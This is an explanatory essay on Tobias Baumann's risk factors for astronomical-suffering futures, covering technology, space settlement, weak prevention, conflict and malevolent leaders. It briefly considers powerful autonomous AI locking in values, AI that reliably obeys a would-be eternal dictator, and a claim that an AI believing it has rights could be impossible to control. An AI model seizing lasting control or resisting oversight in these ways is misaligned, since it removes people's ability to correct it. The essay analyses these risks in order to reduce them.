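# Tobias Baumann's "Risk factors for s-risks"

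## What s-risks are and why Baumann looks for risk factors

*Risk factors for s-risks* is a short essay by Tobias Baumann about conditions that would make a future with astronomical amounts of suffering more likely or worse. An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is the risk of such a future. Baumann published the essay in February 2019 and rewrote it in 2022, and the two versions list different conditions. Much of the writing on s-risks comes from people in or near effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to help others the most.

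Baumann is a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering and a researcher there. He previously worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and researched cooperative AI at University College London, according to the center's *Team* page. He also wrote the book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), an introduction to s-risks. Its seventh chapter has the same title as the essay, according to the table of contents in his announcement, *New book on s-risks*.

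### What counts as an s-risk

An s-risk is a risk of suffering that exceeds present suffering on Earth by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Baumann (2018) gives this threshold in a footnote to *A typology of s-risks* to exclude factory farming, purely on the basis of size. Humans killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, according to Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*. The suffering of those animals is already part of the present total, so it can't exceed that total a thousandfold. Even a farming system a thousand times larger, killing some 70 trillion animals a year, might fall short of the threshold, because wild animals are the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth and their suffering is also part of the present total.

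Other definitions use other baselines. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, compares an s-risk with all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far, and quotes an older definition that compares it with expected future suffering. A future with suffering minds spread over many star systems would probably meet all of these definitions, so the choice between them matters little to the essay.

Mat Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, a journal review of *Avoiding the Worst*, finds Baumann's definition too restrictive because it leaves out industrial animal farming, and would rather count any future with "substantial amounts of suffering". Rozas also objects to adding up total suffering. If humanity filled the universe with beings whose lives were wonderful except for a few minutes of very mild discomfort, enough of them would make a serious s-risk on Baumann's definition, which seems wrong. In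 a 2017 talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, Max Daniel avoids this problem by defining s-risks in terms of *severe* suffering on a cosmic scale. Both of Rozas's objections concern the book, but the essay relies on the same concept.

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about:

- An **incidental** s-risk is one where suffering is a by-product of pursuing some other goal. An advanced AI system might run enormous numbers of simulated minds to predict how people will behave, and the simulated minds might suffer.
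- An **agential** s-risk is one where an agent causes suffering on purpose, as a sadistic dictator with far more powerful technology than today's might.
- A **natural** s-risk arises without any powerful agent. Wild animal suffering would be one if it were common on many planets.

The category of an s-risk depends on who causes the suffering and how. If humans carried wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as incidental rather than natural. He worries least about natural s-risks, since astronomers have seen no alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on the scale of an s-risk. He also warns that his examples might cover only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest coming from mechanisms nobody has thought of.

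An s-risk would fill the future with terrible experience, whereas extinction would end experience. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, makes the same contrast. The relation to *existential* risk is less clear, because that term covers both extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In Baumann's FAQ, an empty universe is an existential catastrophe without suffering, while uncontrolled AI could bring both existential catastrophe and suffering. A flourishing civilisation whose software included "suffering subroutines", processes that feel something like pain, would be an s-risk but arguably not an existential catastrophe, though someone who thinks a future full of suffering can't count as humanity's full potential will disagree. In his talk, Daniel classes s-risks as a kind of existential risk, with a caveat about this same case.

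The difference matters in practice. Daniel points out that disaster shelters may lower the chance of extinction but do roughly nothing to improve the future that survivors build. He also argues that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni, writing six years later for the same organisation, thinks the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Both are judging unprecedented events, and it's hard to see what evidence would settle the question.

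### What a risk factor is

A risk factor is a condition that is not itself the catastrophe but raises its probability or its severity. Write $S$ for the event that an s-risk comes about, $X$ for the amount of suffering if it does, and $F$ for the condition. Then $F$ is a risk factor if at least one of these holds:

$$P(S \mid F) > P(S \mid \neg F) \qquad \text{or} \qquad E[X \mid S, F] > E[X \mid S, \neg F]$$

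Under the first inequality, an s-risk is more probable with the condition than without it. Under the second, the expected suffering, given that an s-risk happens, is greater with the condition. The notation is a paraphrase of Baumann's verbal definition, but it leaves out his causal claim. He says that risk factors *increase* the risk, whereas a condition could satisfy either inequality merely by accompanying the real cause. Someone who wants to lower the risk by changing the condition needs to know that it is a cause.

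In *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), Baumann takes the idea of a risk factor from disaster prevention. His opening example is inadequate governance, which causes no particular disaster but can hamper the response when one strikes and so increase the damage. This usage is standard in that field. *Underlying disaster risk drivers*, from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), lists poverty, inequality and unplanned urbanisation among conditions that leave people more exposed and vulnerable or less able to cope.

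The 2022 version uses a medical analogy instead, with poor diet and lack of exercise as examples. The two analogies illustrate different halves of the definition. Bad governance mostly makes a disaster worse once it has begun, while a poor diet makes illness more likely in the first place. Most important for Baumann's purposes, a poor diet makes *many* illnesses more likely, so a doctor can advise a patient to eat better without knowing which disease the patient would otherwise get.

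The philosopher Toby Ord developed a parallel notion in *The Precipice* (2020), where an existential risk factor is anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. Ord also borrowed from health research, which measures the ill health caused by each disease but also estimates how much of the total would disappear if nobody smoked. He guesses that eliminating war between great powers this century might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk, which he puts at about one in six, so the reduction could be more than a percentage point. Ord's definition includes only probability, but Baumann has to include severity as well, because one s-risk could involve a thousand times as much suffering as another. Baumann credits a comment by Max Daniel as the inspiration for his essay, which came out in 2019, before Ord's book. The essay doesn't quantify any single factor.

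### Why conditions and not scenarios

The 2019 essay justifies its approach in a single sentence: looking at individual scenarios "tends to be highly speculative", so it will look at risk factors instead. Baumann's other essays supply most of what a fuller argument needs. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Any particular story about how an s-risk comes about is speculative.
2. Telling such a story in detail makes it seem more representative than it is.
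3. Many different routes to an s-risk depend on the same few conditions.
4. People can judge those conditions, and perhaps change them, even where they can't judge the routes.
5. So it makes sense to study and reduce the conditions.

The first premise is easy to accept. Baumann compares us to medieval scholars, who could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb. He adds that work on s-risks lacks clear feedback loops, so nobody soon finds out whether a forecast or a precaution was any good.

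The second premise is about availability bias, the tendency to treat an example that comes readily to mind as more typical than it is. Someone who reads ten pages about a sadistic dictator will probably think too much about dictators. (Daniel argues that the same bias also leads people to *underestimate* s-risks as a class, because they have no past example to recall.) Availability bias alone isn't a reason to avoid scenarios altogether, though. In his typology, Baumann counters the bias by sketching many of them briefly.

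The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Baumann supports only indirectly. In an introductory essay on s-risks, Baumann (2017) calls them disjunctive, meaning that they could come about in many unrelated ways, so the chance that at least one occurs may be significant even if each known scenario is very unlikely. For example, a hundred independent scenarios with a hypothetical probability of 1 in 10,000 each would give a total probability of about 1 percent. If some condition doubled the probability of every scenario, the total would roughly double too, and we could know this without knowing which scenario to worry about.

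But this works for unforeseen scenarios only if the condition affects them in the same way as the foreseen ones. That seems plausible for very general conditions. A civilisation that doesn't care about suffering, for example, is less likely to stop it, whatever the source. The more specific the condition, the more its danger depends on a particular scenario. The 2019 essay itself relies on such scenarios, including rival powers separated by intergalactic distances and simulations detailed enough to contain digital minds. So the method still needs scenarios, but in less detail, and an error in any one of them matters less.

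The medical analogy invites an objection to the fourth premise, which comes from the history of the term and not from a critic of the essay. Medicine found its risk factors by counting cases. Menotti and Puddu (2024), in *In Search of Risk Factors*, trace the phrase to a 1961 article from the Framingham Heart Study. They describe the classic design of such research as choosing a population, measuring everyone in it, and re-examining them periodically to record who falls ill or dies. The 1961 article, by William Kannel, reported six years of follow-up. High cholesterol, high blood pressure and a thickened heart muscle predicted later coronary heart disease, according to *Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk assessment*, a statement by the American Society for Preventive Cardiology. But no one has ever observed an s-risk come about, and there is only one civilisation to follow up, so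 it is unclear what justifies calling a condition a risk factor for an s-risk.

S-risks have partial precedents. Baumann's introduction describes factory farming as structurally similar to an incidental s-risk, but smaller. Nobody set out to make animals suffer. Technology made cheap meat possible, buyers wanted it, and few people cared enough about the animals to stop it. DiGiovanni accepts that catastrophes on the scale of an s-risk are unprecedented, but thinks the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all suffering in Earth's history. He also cites the systematic cruelty of dictators as a precedent for intentional harm. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, adds slavery and wild animal suffering.

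This reply is partly convincing. The precedents show that the mechanisms are real, since technology combined with indifference has produced suffering on a huge scale, and cruel people have held great power. That is decent evidence about whether a condition raises or lowers the risk, but weak evidence about how much. The Framingham researchers measured people before anyone knew who would fall ill, and could compare those who did with those who didn't. Working from a list of atrocities means starting with the bad outcomes and looking back for what they had in common, without a matching list of societies where the same conditions did no such harm. Menotti and Puddu note that backward-looking studies in heart research, which at least had a comparison group, proved of minimal value next to studies that followed people forward. Going from 70 billion animals to something thousands of times larger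 is also an extrapolation, and some conditions, above all settling space, have no close historical precedent.

Under Rozas's looser definition, factory farming would count as an actual s-risk rather than a precedent. This wouldn't help much, because evidence about "substantial" suffering still wouldn't show what causes astronomical suffering. Ord's existential risk factors have the same weakness, and his figure of one-tenth is an estimate, not a measurement. Baumann's factors are best read as informed hypotheses about causes, with some historical support, and not as established risk factors like those in cardiology.

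### The two versions

The 2019 version appeared on Baumann's website about s-risks and was cross-posted to a blog where researchers could explore their own ideas. The cross-posted copy is the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*. The 2022 version is on the Center for Reducing Suffering's website and matches the chapter in the book. Both versions list four factors.

| 2019 version | 2022 version |
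| --- | --- |
| Advanced technological capabilities | Advanced technology and space colonisation |
| Lack of efforts to prevent s-risks | Lack of adequate prevention |
| Inadequate security and law enforcement | Conflict and hostility |
| Polarisation and divergence of values | Malevolent actors |

In each of the first two rows, the 2022 factor is nearly the same as the 2019 one under a new name. The 2019 text already discussed space colonisation, which the later version moves into the heading. The last two rows don't match one to one. Conflict and hostility overlap with the old polarisation factor, which included escalating conflicts between factions. The 2019 text discussed people who want to do harm under both security and polarisation, while the 2022 version gives them their own heading and drops the one for security. Writers who mention Baumann's "four risk factors" without a date usually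 mean the 2022 list, which is the one commonly cited.

The essay drew little attention at first. Baumann posted a link to it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 13 February 2019, where it received 41 points and comments from two readers. His announcement of the book on the same site in October 2022 received 294 points and 27 comments, according to the forum's *S-risk* topic page. In 2019, the reader JanBrauner praised the clear writing and called risk factors "a really useful concept here". The other reader, EvanWard, liked the approach but suggested a factor that the list might have missed, the decoupling of well-being from survival. Ward meant anything, such as genetic engineering, that makes organisms better at surviving and reproducing regardless of how their lives feel to them. Farm animals seem to be an example, since their numbers depend on demand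 for meat and hardly at all on whether their lives go well. Baumann thanked JanBrauner but did not reply to Ward, and the 2022 list has no heading for Ward's factor.

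## Technology, space settlement and the lack of will to prevent suffering

Baumann lists technology first in both versions of the essay. He argues that only advanced technology gives a civilisation the capacity to create astronomical suffering, so a humanity without such technology, or one that never leaves Earth, can cause only a limited amount. In the 2019 version, he hedges this claim with "arguably". Natural s-risks are an exception because they need no technology.

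This makes technology an unusual risk factor. People who never smoke can still get lung cancer, but without advanced technology, the chance of a human-caused s-risk is close to zero, so any appreciable chance with the technology satisfies the first inequality in the definition. Technology is almost certainly a risk factor, but we learn very little from this about how big the risk is once the technology exists. Baumann adds that he doesn't think technology or space settlement is bad in itself, but that it raises the stakes.

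### Space, artificial minds and Bostrom's urn

Space settlement matters because it multiplies the number of beings who could suffer. In the 2022 version, Baumann gives figures of 100 to 400 billion stars in our galaxy and 100 to 200 billion galaxies, which makes at least $10^{22}$ stars. The expansion of the universe puts most of those galaxies permanently out of reach, but settling a tiny fraction of our own could still greatly increase suffering. If a thousand settled planets each contained as much suffering as Earth does now, the total would be a thousand times the present amount, and even on the lower figure, a thousand stars are only one in every hundred million in our galaxy. The assumption that each planet would contain as much suffering as Earth is questionable, because most sentient beings on Earth are wild animals, and settlers living in sealed habitats without animals would probably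 cause far less suffering per planet.

Artificial sentience, the capacity of a digital or other artificial mind to feel, could produce victims even if people never settle other planets. Raising another pig takes months of food and shelter, but anyone with the hardware can copy a program in seconds. If some programs can suffer, the number of victims depends mostly on how much computing power exists and how people use it.

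Nobody knows whether software can suffer. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked some respondents for the probability that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by a given date. The researchers' median answers were 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, and the public's were 5%, 30% and 60%. These are guesses about an unsolved problem, and subjective experience is broader than suffering. Still, the worry about artificial victims doesn't depend on assumptions peculiar to s-risk researchers.

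Baumann adapts an analogy from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to explain how a single invention could change the risk. Bostrom compares developing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. A few of the balls are black and represent technologies that would make it far easier to cause massive destruction or human extinction. In Baumann's version, they represent technologies that would make it far easier to create suffering, such as the ability to simulate digital minds, or that would give someone a new reason to create it.

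He then limits the analogy in a footnote. For extinction, the order of the draws matters most, because a civilisation that draws a black ball before it has any protection may not survive to draw again. S-risks depend instead on the state a civilisation reaches at technological maturity, when it has every possible technology. Baumann doesn't explain why, but presumably it is because a mature civilisation that lasts for billions of years will cause nearly all of its suffering after it reaches maturity.

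If the footnote is right, blocking a dangerous invention only delays it, unless humanity never reaches technological maturity. People could still influence who holds the complete set of technologies, what those holders care about, and whether they can make and keep agreements. The first factor would therefore matter much less in practice than the other three.

But the footnote is too strong if read literally. Elsewhere in the essay, Baumann warns that people may have to prevent some s-risks long before the suffering happens, and gives powerful autonomous AI as an example. Suppose such AI arrives before anyone has developed good safety measures, and the first systems fix the values of everything that follows. This would be lock-in, in which values or power structures become permanent or nearly so. The mature civilisation would have the same technologies either way, but it would use them according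 to different values. The order of inventions therefore matters for s-risks too, insofar as it affects who or what ends up in charge.

### Whether progress removes suffering by itself

Technology can also reduce suffering. Baumann's example is better methods of stunning animals before slaughter, and he thinks future technology might similarly make incidental suffering easier to avoid.

In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, Ben West (2017) argues that technological progress should lead away from suffering. He starts from the premise that humans are generally lazy and not evil, so they will cause suffering only where it saves them effort. He adds that the most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering. For instance, cars and trucks replaced horses and mules on farms, and meat grown without a conscious animal may one day be cheaper than meat from a farm.

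In *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering* (2023), the researcher Jim Buhler rejects this inference. He argues that machines replaced mules because mules have physical limits, not because they suffered. If mules had felt nothing, trucks would still have done the job better. The historical link between suffering and inefficiency is therefore a lucky coincidence, and it gives no reason to expect the same of digital minds, which wouldn't have the limits of an animal body. Buhler adds that suffering might even be useful for some purposes, such as scientific experiments in which sentience plays a key role.

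West replied in the comments with a counterexample. Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, is very efficient and almost certainly doesn't suffer, and West would expect a sorting program that did suffer to be slower. (He overstates its efficiency by calling it provably the most efficient method, but the example still works.) He didn't know whether the pattern extends to more complex programs, but doubted that anyone could be 90% confident that it doesn't. Buhler was sympathetic, but answered that the example is about suffering used to *motivate* a program. In an experiment on pain, there would be suffering because the experimenter wanted to study it.

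West also objected that a few examples of useful suffering don't make the future bad overall, which would require most computation to involve suffering. This is a fair point about the overall balance, and Buhler said he wasn't arguing that the future would be bad. But it gives little reassurance about s-risks, because Baumann's threshold is an absolute amount of suffering. A very large civilisation could pass it even if only a tiny fraction of its computation caused suffering.

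Buhler's title goes further than his argument. He shows that past examples give no good reason to *expect* progress to favour painless methods, which he calls his main point in the comments. It doesn't follow that there will be no correlation. Another commenter, CEvans, suggested that one could arise because technology has made resources less scarce, which allowed groups to care about outsiders without putting themselves at a disadvantage. Buhler agreed, but noted that this is a different argument from the one he was attacking.

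Baumann's point about stunning still holds. Buhler separates two claims that West conflates: that efficient methods involve less suffering, and that technology makes suffering easier to avoid. He disputes only the first and tentatively accepts the second, which stunning illustrates, though he calls it "pretty weak on its own". The second claim is weak because someone still has to want to make the effort. On West's view, even an indifferent civilisation would gradually cause less suffering, while on Baumann's, this requires at least some people who care.

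Space settlement might also reduce suffering if alien civilisations exist. Baumann's claim that settlement multiplies the number of sentient beings assumes, as he says, that the universe is currently empty. If others would settle the same region anyway and treat their victims worse, human expansion could lower the total. Buhler (2023) considers this possibility in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* but thinks it is outweighed, because creating suffering seems far easier than reducing the suffering that another civilisation creates. That seems right as a default, but the whole question depends on aliens about whom we have no evidence.

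### Why prevention might be lacking

The second factor is a lack of adequate efforts to prevent s-risks. The substantive claim is that most s-risks are avoidable in principle if enough people want to avoid them. Without this claim, the factor would be close to a tautology, since "adequate" efforts are presumably those that succeed.

Across the two versions, Baumann gives several reasons why people might fail to prevent s-risks. Those in charge may be unaware of the risk. Humanity tends to deal with problems as they arise, and Baumann accepts that this often works and may work for many s-risks. This approach fails when prevention requires foresight, because it is too late to act once the suffering starts. Institutions may also be too weak to act on a warning, or competitors may skip precautions for fear of falling behind.

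People might also know about the risk and be able to stop it, but not care. Baumann connects this indifference with a narrow moral circle (the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account). A society whose circle includes only humans may ignore any amount of suffering in animals or artificial minds. People who do care may choose the wrong measures, or tie the cause so closely to one political camp that everyone else rejects it.

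These reasons call for different remedies. A report or a conference might help with unawareness, but would do little about indifference.

### How far a little concern goes

Indifference is less hopeless than it sounds, because Baumann thinks that "even low levels of concern for suffering could go a long way". He says this of a world with advanced technology, few people who care, and a political system that arrives at fair compromises. Filled in, the argument is:

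1. Most s-risks are avoidable.
2. Avoiding them is often cheap, and better technology may make it cheaper.
3. Some people care about preventing them, and most of the rest are indifferent, not opposed.
4. The majority has to bargain with the minority, or at least take its wishes into account.
5. So the minority can get the safeguards it wants.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a civilisation produces 1,000 units of output a year. A minority that cares about suffering holds 2% of the bargaining power, so it decides how to spend 20 units. A safeguard against some s-risk would require the majority to give up 0.1% of output, or 1 unit. The minority offers the majority 5 of its 20 units for the safeguard. If the majority accepts, it will be 4 units better off, even if it does not care about suffering at all. The minority will get the safeguard and keep 15 units.

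More generally, let $b$ be the minority's share of output, $c$ the cost of the safeguard to the majority as a share of output, and $p$ the price that the minority pays. If the minority wants the safeguard more than anything else it could buy, both sides gain from any price with

$$c < p \le b$$

Such a price exists whenever $c$ is smaller than $b$. In the example, $b$ is twenty times $c$, so a wide range of prices would work.

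The second premise fails if the safeguard is expensive. At 5% of output it would cost 50 units, and the minority couldn't buy it even by giving up everything it has. The majority would have to care enough to cover the other 30 units. Many cheap safeguards could cause the same problem. S-risks could come about in many unrelated ways, so a civilisation might need thirty safeguards at 0.1% of output each, and the 3% total would exceed the minority's 2%. Baumann doesn't discuss this case, which favours safeguards that work against many s-risks at once.

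If the majority needn't bargain, the fourth premise fails, and it no longer matters how much the safeguard requires. A ruler who can take the minority's 20 units has no reason to sell it anything, even for 1 unit. Baumann explicitly requires fair compromise, so this isn't an objection to what he wrote, but the requirement is demanding. The third premise also excludes people who *want* the victims to suffer, since the safeguard would require a large sacrifice from them by taking away what they want.

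Farm animals provide a rough test of this argument, with mixed results. Many countries require slaughterhouses to stun animals, which costs little. Most of these countries still allow intensive farming, which would cost producers and consumers much more to give up. This roughly fits the argument, but it also means that cheap measures can leave most of the suffering in place.

### Successors who may not care

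The compromise argument depends on a minority still having some power when the suffering is at stake. Buhler's second essay gives a reason to doubt that a minority will have any, though he wasn't responding to Baumann's argument.

Buhler imagines two groups competing to settle space. Both value pleasure, but only the first cares about avoiding suffering. It expects that reckless expansion would cause some suffering, so it spends time and resources on precautions. The second group has no reason to take these precautions, so it expands faster and ends up with more of the universe. Buhler calls this the "Upside-focused Colonist Curse". His earlier post, *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, defends the more general claim that values which favour expansion will be more common among the civilisations that expand the most.

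Even a small handicap could add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two groups start out equal, and that in each period the careful group's resources grow by 9% and the careless group's by 10%. After about 430 periods, the careful group holds only 2% of the total. After about 760, it holds 0.1%, which is too little for the safeguard in the example above. But compound growth can't continue indefinitely in space. At a fixed top speed, the volume of a settled region grows only with the cube of time, so a small handicap might matter much less.

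Buhler thinks the careful group could only partly rely on expanding first and preventing suffering later. Settlers might run suffering simulations as part of settlement, and they would need to prepare for conflicts with other civilisations before meeting them. If the careful people instead joined the careless project and urged caution from within, they would slow it down, and he expects the project to push them out over time.

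The commenters mostly questioned the size of the effect. CMD said that forecasting the distant future is too hard to treat any one influence as dominant without evidence, and that strong selection in biology and culture has produced very diverse results. Charlie Guthmann answered that Buhler is predicting only one trait, much as someone looking at a picture of a rainforest can guess that its animals are mostly selfish without knowing which animals live there. dotsam cited the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that only open societies that correct their errors can keep gaining knowledge. On this view, such societies would also make moral progress and outlast careless ones.

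Buhler is "deeply uncertain" how strong the effect is, and nobody has measured it. It also depends on groups racing to settle space. If the major powers agreed on rules before settlement began, a group wouldn't lose ground by being careful. So the curse is best read as a reason to resolve questions about suffering early, while people who care about it still have influence. Buhler similarly argues that people today should give s-risks more priority.

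### When compassion makes threats possible

Baumann himself raises the other challenge in a footnote to the 2019 version, where he restricts the claim about indifference to incidental and natural s-risks. The effect of indifference on agential s-risks is unclear, because more compassion may also lead to more of them.

Baumann doesn't explain this in the essay, but the likely mechanism is extortion, because a wider moral circle gives blackmailers more potential victims to threaten. Suppose someone threatens to torture a million simulated minds unless a government hands over some territory. If the government doesn't care about simulated minds, there is no point in making the threat. If it cares a great deal, the threat may work, and the blackmailer may carry it out if the government refuses.

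How serious this is depends on how often people would make such threats and carry them out, which is a matter of conflict and security more than of compassion. The two effects may also grow at different rates. If the compromise argument is right, a little concern is enough to secure the safeguards against incidental suffering that require little sacrifice. But threateners could extort little from a group with 2% of the power, so threats would become attractive mainly once concern is widespread among the powerful. Going from no concern to some concern therefore seems likely to help, while the case for going from some to a great deal is less clear. This is speculative, but it suggests that Baumann's footnote is a reason to combine compassion with protection against threats rather than to prefer indifference.

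### Concern for artificial minds so far

Recent surveys suggest that far more than a tiny minority of people already express concern for artificial minds. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that US adults' moral concern for the well-being of AI rose between 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five thought that some AI systems were already sentient. Respondents to a survey by Dreksler and colleagues were largely divided on whether society should protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience for the systems' own sake. Support for protecting such systems was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

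This fits the premise that some people care and many don't. But the question was about systems that respondents were *confident* had subjective experience, and people may never be that confident in practice. When Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely we would be to recognise such a system, both groups gave a median of 60%. Agreeing with a survey statement also requires no sacrifice, and factory farming continues despite much stronger current support for protecting animals.

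One AI developer has taken a small practical step. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published in October, addresses abusive behaviour toward the company's models. The resulting ban applies only in "extreme cases where users repeatedly act cruelly toward our models, with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. The policy doesn't explicitly mention model welfare, as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) notes, so it is weak evidence of moral concern.

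Even this much is controversial. The AI executive Mustafa Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, insists that AI systems don't suffer, and criticises Anthropic for training its model Claude to treat its own moral status as an open question. He thinks that an AI that believes it may have rights could be impossible to control. If he is right, some ways of showing concern for AI have much greater downsides than they seem to, which would undermine the premise that safeguards require little sacrifice.

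Anthropic probably gives up almost nothing by adopting the ban, so it is the kind of safeguard we would expect people to adopt first if the compromise argument is right. But the ban covers only cruelty without a purpose, so it wouldn't apply to incidental s-risks, which come from things that people want, such as a useful experiment or a profitable service.

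## Conflict, weak security and malevolent actors, human and artificial

The compromise argument depends on a majority being willing to grant a minority a safeguard that requires little sacrifice, in exchange for something else. Hostility between the two groups can prevent this trade even when both would benefit.

### Disagreement and hostility

Baumann considers disagreement dangerous when the two sides' values have little in common or directly oppose each other, and neither side tries to understand the other. The 2019 version notes that people with very different values may still tolerate one another, for example because they are unsure whether their own moral views are right. Disagreement can even help them trade. A group that mainly wants to settle space and a group that mainly wants to prevent suffering can each give up something that matters little to it.

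In the earlier example, the majority gained 4 units by selling the safeguard. Suppose that the safeguard is worth 20 units to the minority, which pays 5 and so gains 15. If the majority also resents the minority's gains, the value of the sale to the majority is

$$4 - 15h$$

where $h$ is how much it minds each unit that the minority gains. An indifferent majority has $h = 0$ and accepts. Once $h$ exceeds 4/15, or about 0.27, the majority refuses a deal that would have made it richer. So fairly mild spite can block a safeguard that pure selfishness would have allowed.

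Powerful factions may also ignore everyone else's moral concerns, including warnings about s-risks. Two countries in an arms race to develop powerful AI might both prefer to go slowly and test each system, but neither will slow down if each expects to lose by doing so alone.

Conflict can also give people a reason to want others to suffer. Baumann writes in his introduction to s-risks that war often brings out the worst in people, and each side might threaten a worst-case outcome to make the other yield. Others may act out of hatred or to avenge a real or alleged wrong. These motives can make an s-risk more severe as well as more likely, because someone who wants revenge has a reason to increase the suffering, whereas a factory farmer has no reason to make animals suffer more than cheap production requires.

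### Weak security and strong defence

Some people will want to cause harm even in a peaceful world, so the 2019 version treats weak security as a separate factor. Baumann connects it with Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition", in which police can't reliably prevent dangerous acts, no global authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives, some of them destructive. Bostrom thinks humanity is in this condition now and should leave it by building effective global governance and preventive policing. He is mostly concerned with existential risks, but Baumann thinks much of the analysis also applies to s-risks.

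Autonomous AI agents could make policing harder. If powerful agents become widespread, Baumann finds it unclear whether or how anyone could police them adequately. This risk factor might be irrelevant if a single power controlled everything, but he thinks it is not too unlikely that many actors with different goals will persist for a very long time. Even if a single power eventually emerged, those earlier actors would have shaped it.

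Baumann thinks that both strong offence and strong defence are dangerous. The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack others successfully compared with defending oneself. Strong offence is the usual worry, because a state that can safely strike first may be tempted to do so. Baumann thinks strong defence may be the bigger concern for s-risks, because nobody can deter a ruler whose territory is impossible to invade, so that ruler can torture anyone inside it. The balance has changed before, in his rough sketch of military history: Stone Age tribes could ambush their neighbours, medieval castles favoured defenders, and modern weapons presumably favour attackers again.

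Baumann's example of strong defence is a civilisation spread over many galaxies with separate rulers. Suppose there are 100 galaxies, and 5 rulers torture their subjects. With perfect defence, the other 95 rulers can't intervene, so the torture continues. Now suppose offence is strong and one ruler conquers all the others, with each equally likely to win. There is then a 5% chance of torture in all 100 galaxies and a 95% chance of none. The expected number of galaxies with torture is 5 either way, but strong offence turns a certain s-risk into an unlikely one that is twenty times as large.

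Whether strong offence or strong defence is worse therefore depends on who would use the offensive power. If the 95 decent rulers worked together, strong offence would let them deter or remove the other 5, and Baumann would be right. But cruel rulers may be more willing to start wars, in which case they would win more than their share. Strong defence would then protect potential victims in the other 95 galaxies from conquest. Baumann's argument doesn't settle which effect is larger, and he makes the claim only tentatively.

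Distance also limits what anyone could do about the balance. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so news of torture there would take about 2.5 million years to reach us, and a response would take at least as long to get there. No plausible weapon would shorten these delays. If people ever settle other galaxies, the best time to influence how the settlers treat their subjects is before they leave.

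Strong defence doesn't prevent extortion either, since a ruler could create victims at home and threaten to hurt them unless distant governments made concessions.

### Malevolent people in power

A more detailed case for worrying about malevolent actors came out before the 2022 version. David Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, define malevolence by four overlapping traits, which psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

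- **Machiavellianism** is a tendency to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality.
- **Narcissism** is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with an excessive need for admiration.
- **Psychopathy** combines callousness, boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt.
- **Sadism** is pleasure in other people's pain.

These traits come in degrees. Many people enjoy a political opponent's mishap, but few would enjoy watching someone torture a prisoner. Althaus and Baumann are concerned with people who have these traits to an extreme degree.

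They first argue that such people often gain power. Their evidence includes Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot, along with studies suggesting that people with dark traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. This is plausible, since narcissists and Machiavellians tend to want power and may be good at getting it.

Althaus and Baumann next argue that malevolent leaders have caused enormous harm. Their evidence is mostly a correlation between dictators' personalities and the atrocities under their rule. They concede that historians may see more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, which would exaggerate the correlation. They reply that personality seems to make a difference even among autocrats, since Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. They also cite Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken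 (2005), who studied leaders' deaths in office and found that individual leaders affect economic growth, especially in autocracies. This is better causal evidence, but it concerns leaders in general rather than malevolent ones.

Every dictator so far has been mortal, and most have depended on generals and officials who could turn against them. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin with AI that reliably obeys him and mind uploading, which would let him live indefinitely by copying his mind onto a computer. If he gained control of the whole world, nobody would be left to restrain any sadistic tendencies, which would be the worst kind of lock-in. This scenario also counts against Bostrom's remedy for weak security, effective global governance and surveillance, because such a ruler would want to capture both.

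Althaus and Baumann conclude that reducing malevolent people's influence would be valuable. However, they are only "somewhat confident" that malevolent leaders worsen broad risk factors such as great power war, and they call the evidence for these links fairly weak.

### Proposed remedies and objections

Althaus and Baumann's main proposal is to develop tests of malevolence that people can't cheat. Most current tests are interviews or questionnaires, so a clever psychopath can lie. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but using them this way would require a lot of scientific progress. Governments and companies could use such tests to screen candidates for very powerful positions, including anyone whose feedback trains a powerful AI system. They also discuss political reforms and, much more controversially, selecting against embryos with extreme genetic scores for dark traits. They don't advocate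 genetic enhancement itself, and they think public campaigning for such selection would be premature.

Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum feared witch hunts, in which politicians would brand their opponents as malevolent. Another asked how anyone could make politicians take a test for malevolence, and pointed out that employers could already test for psychopathy but don't. The reply was that American employers gave about 1.7 million polygraph tests in 1985, even though people can cheat on them. So employers will use even poor tests, but this isn't very reassuring, since a 1988 law banned most such testing. One author later commented that he had become more pessimistic about technological remedies and more optimistic about investigative journalism and support for whistleblowers.

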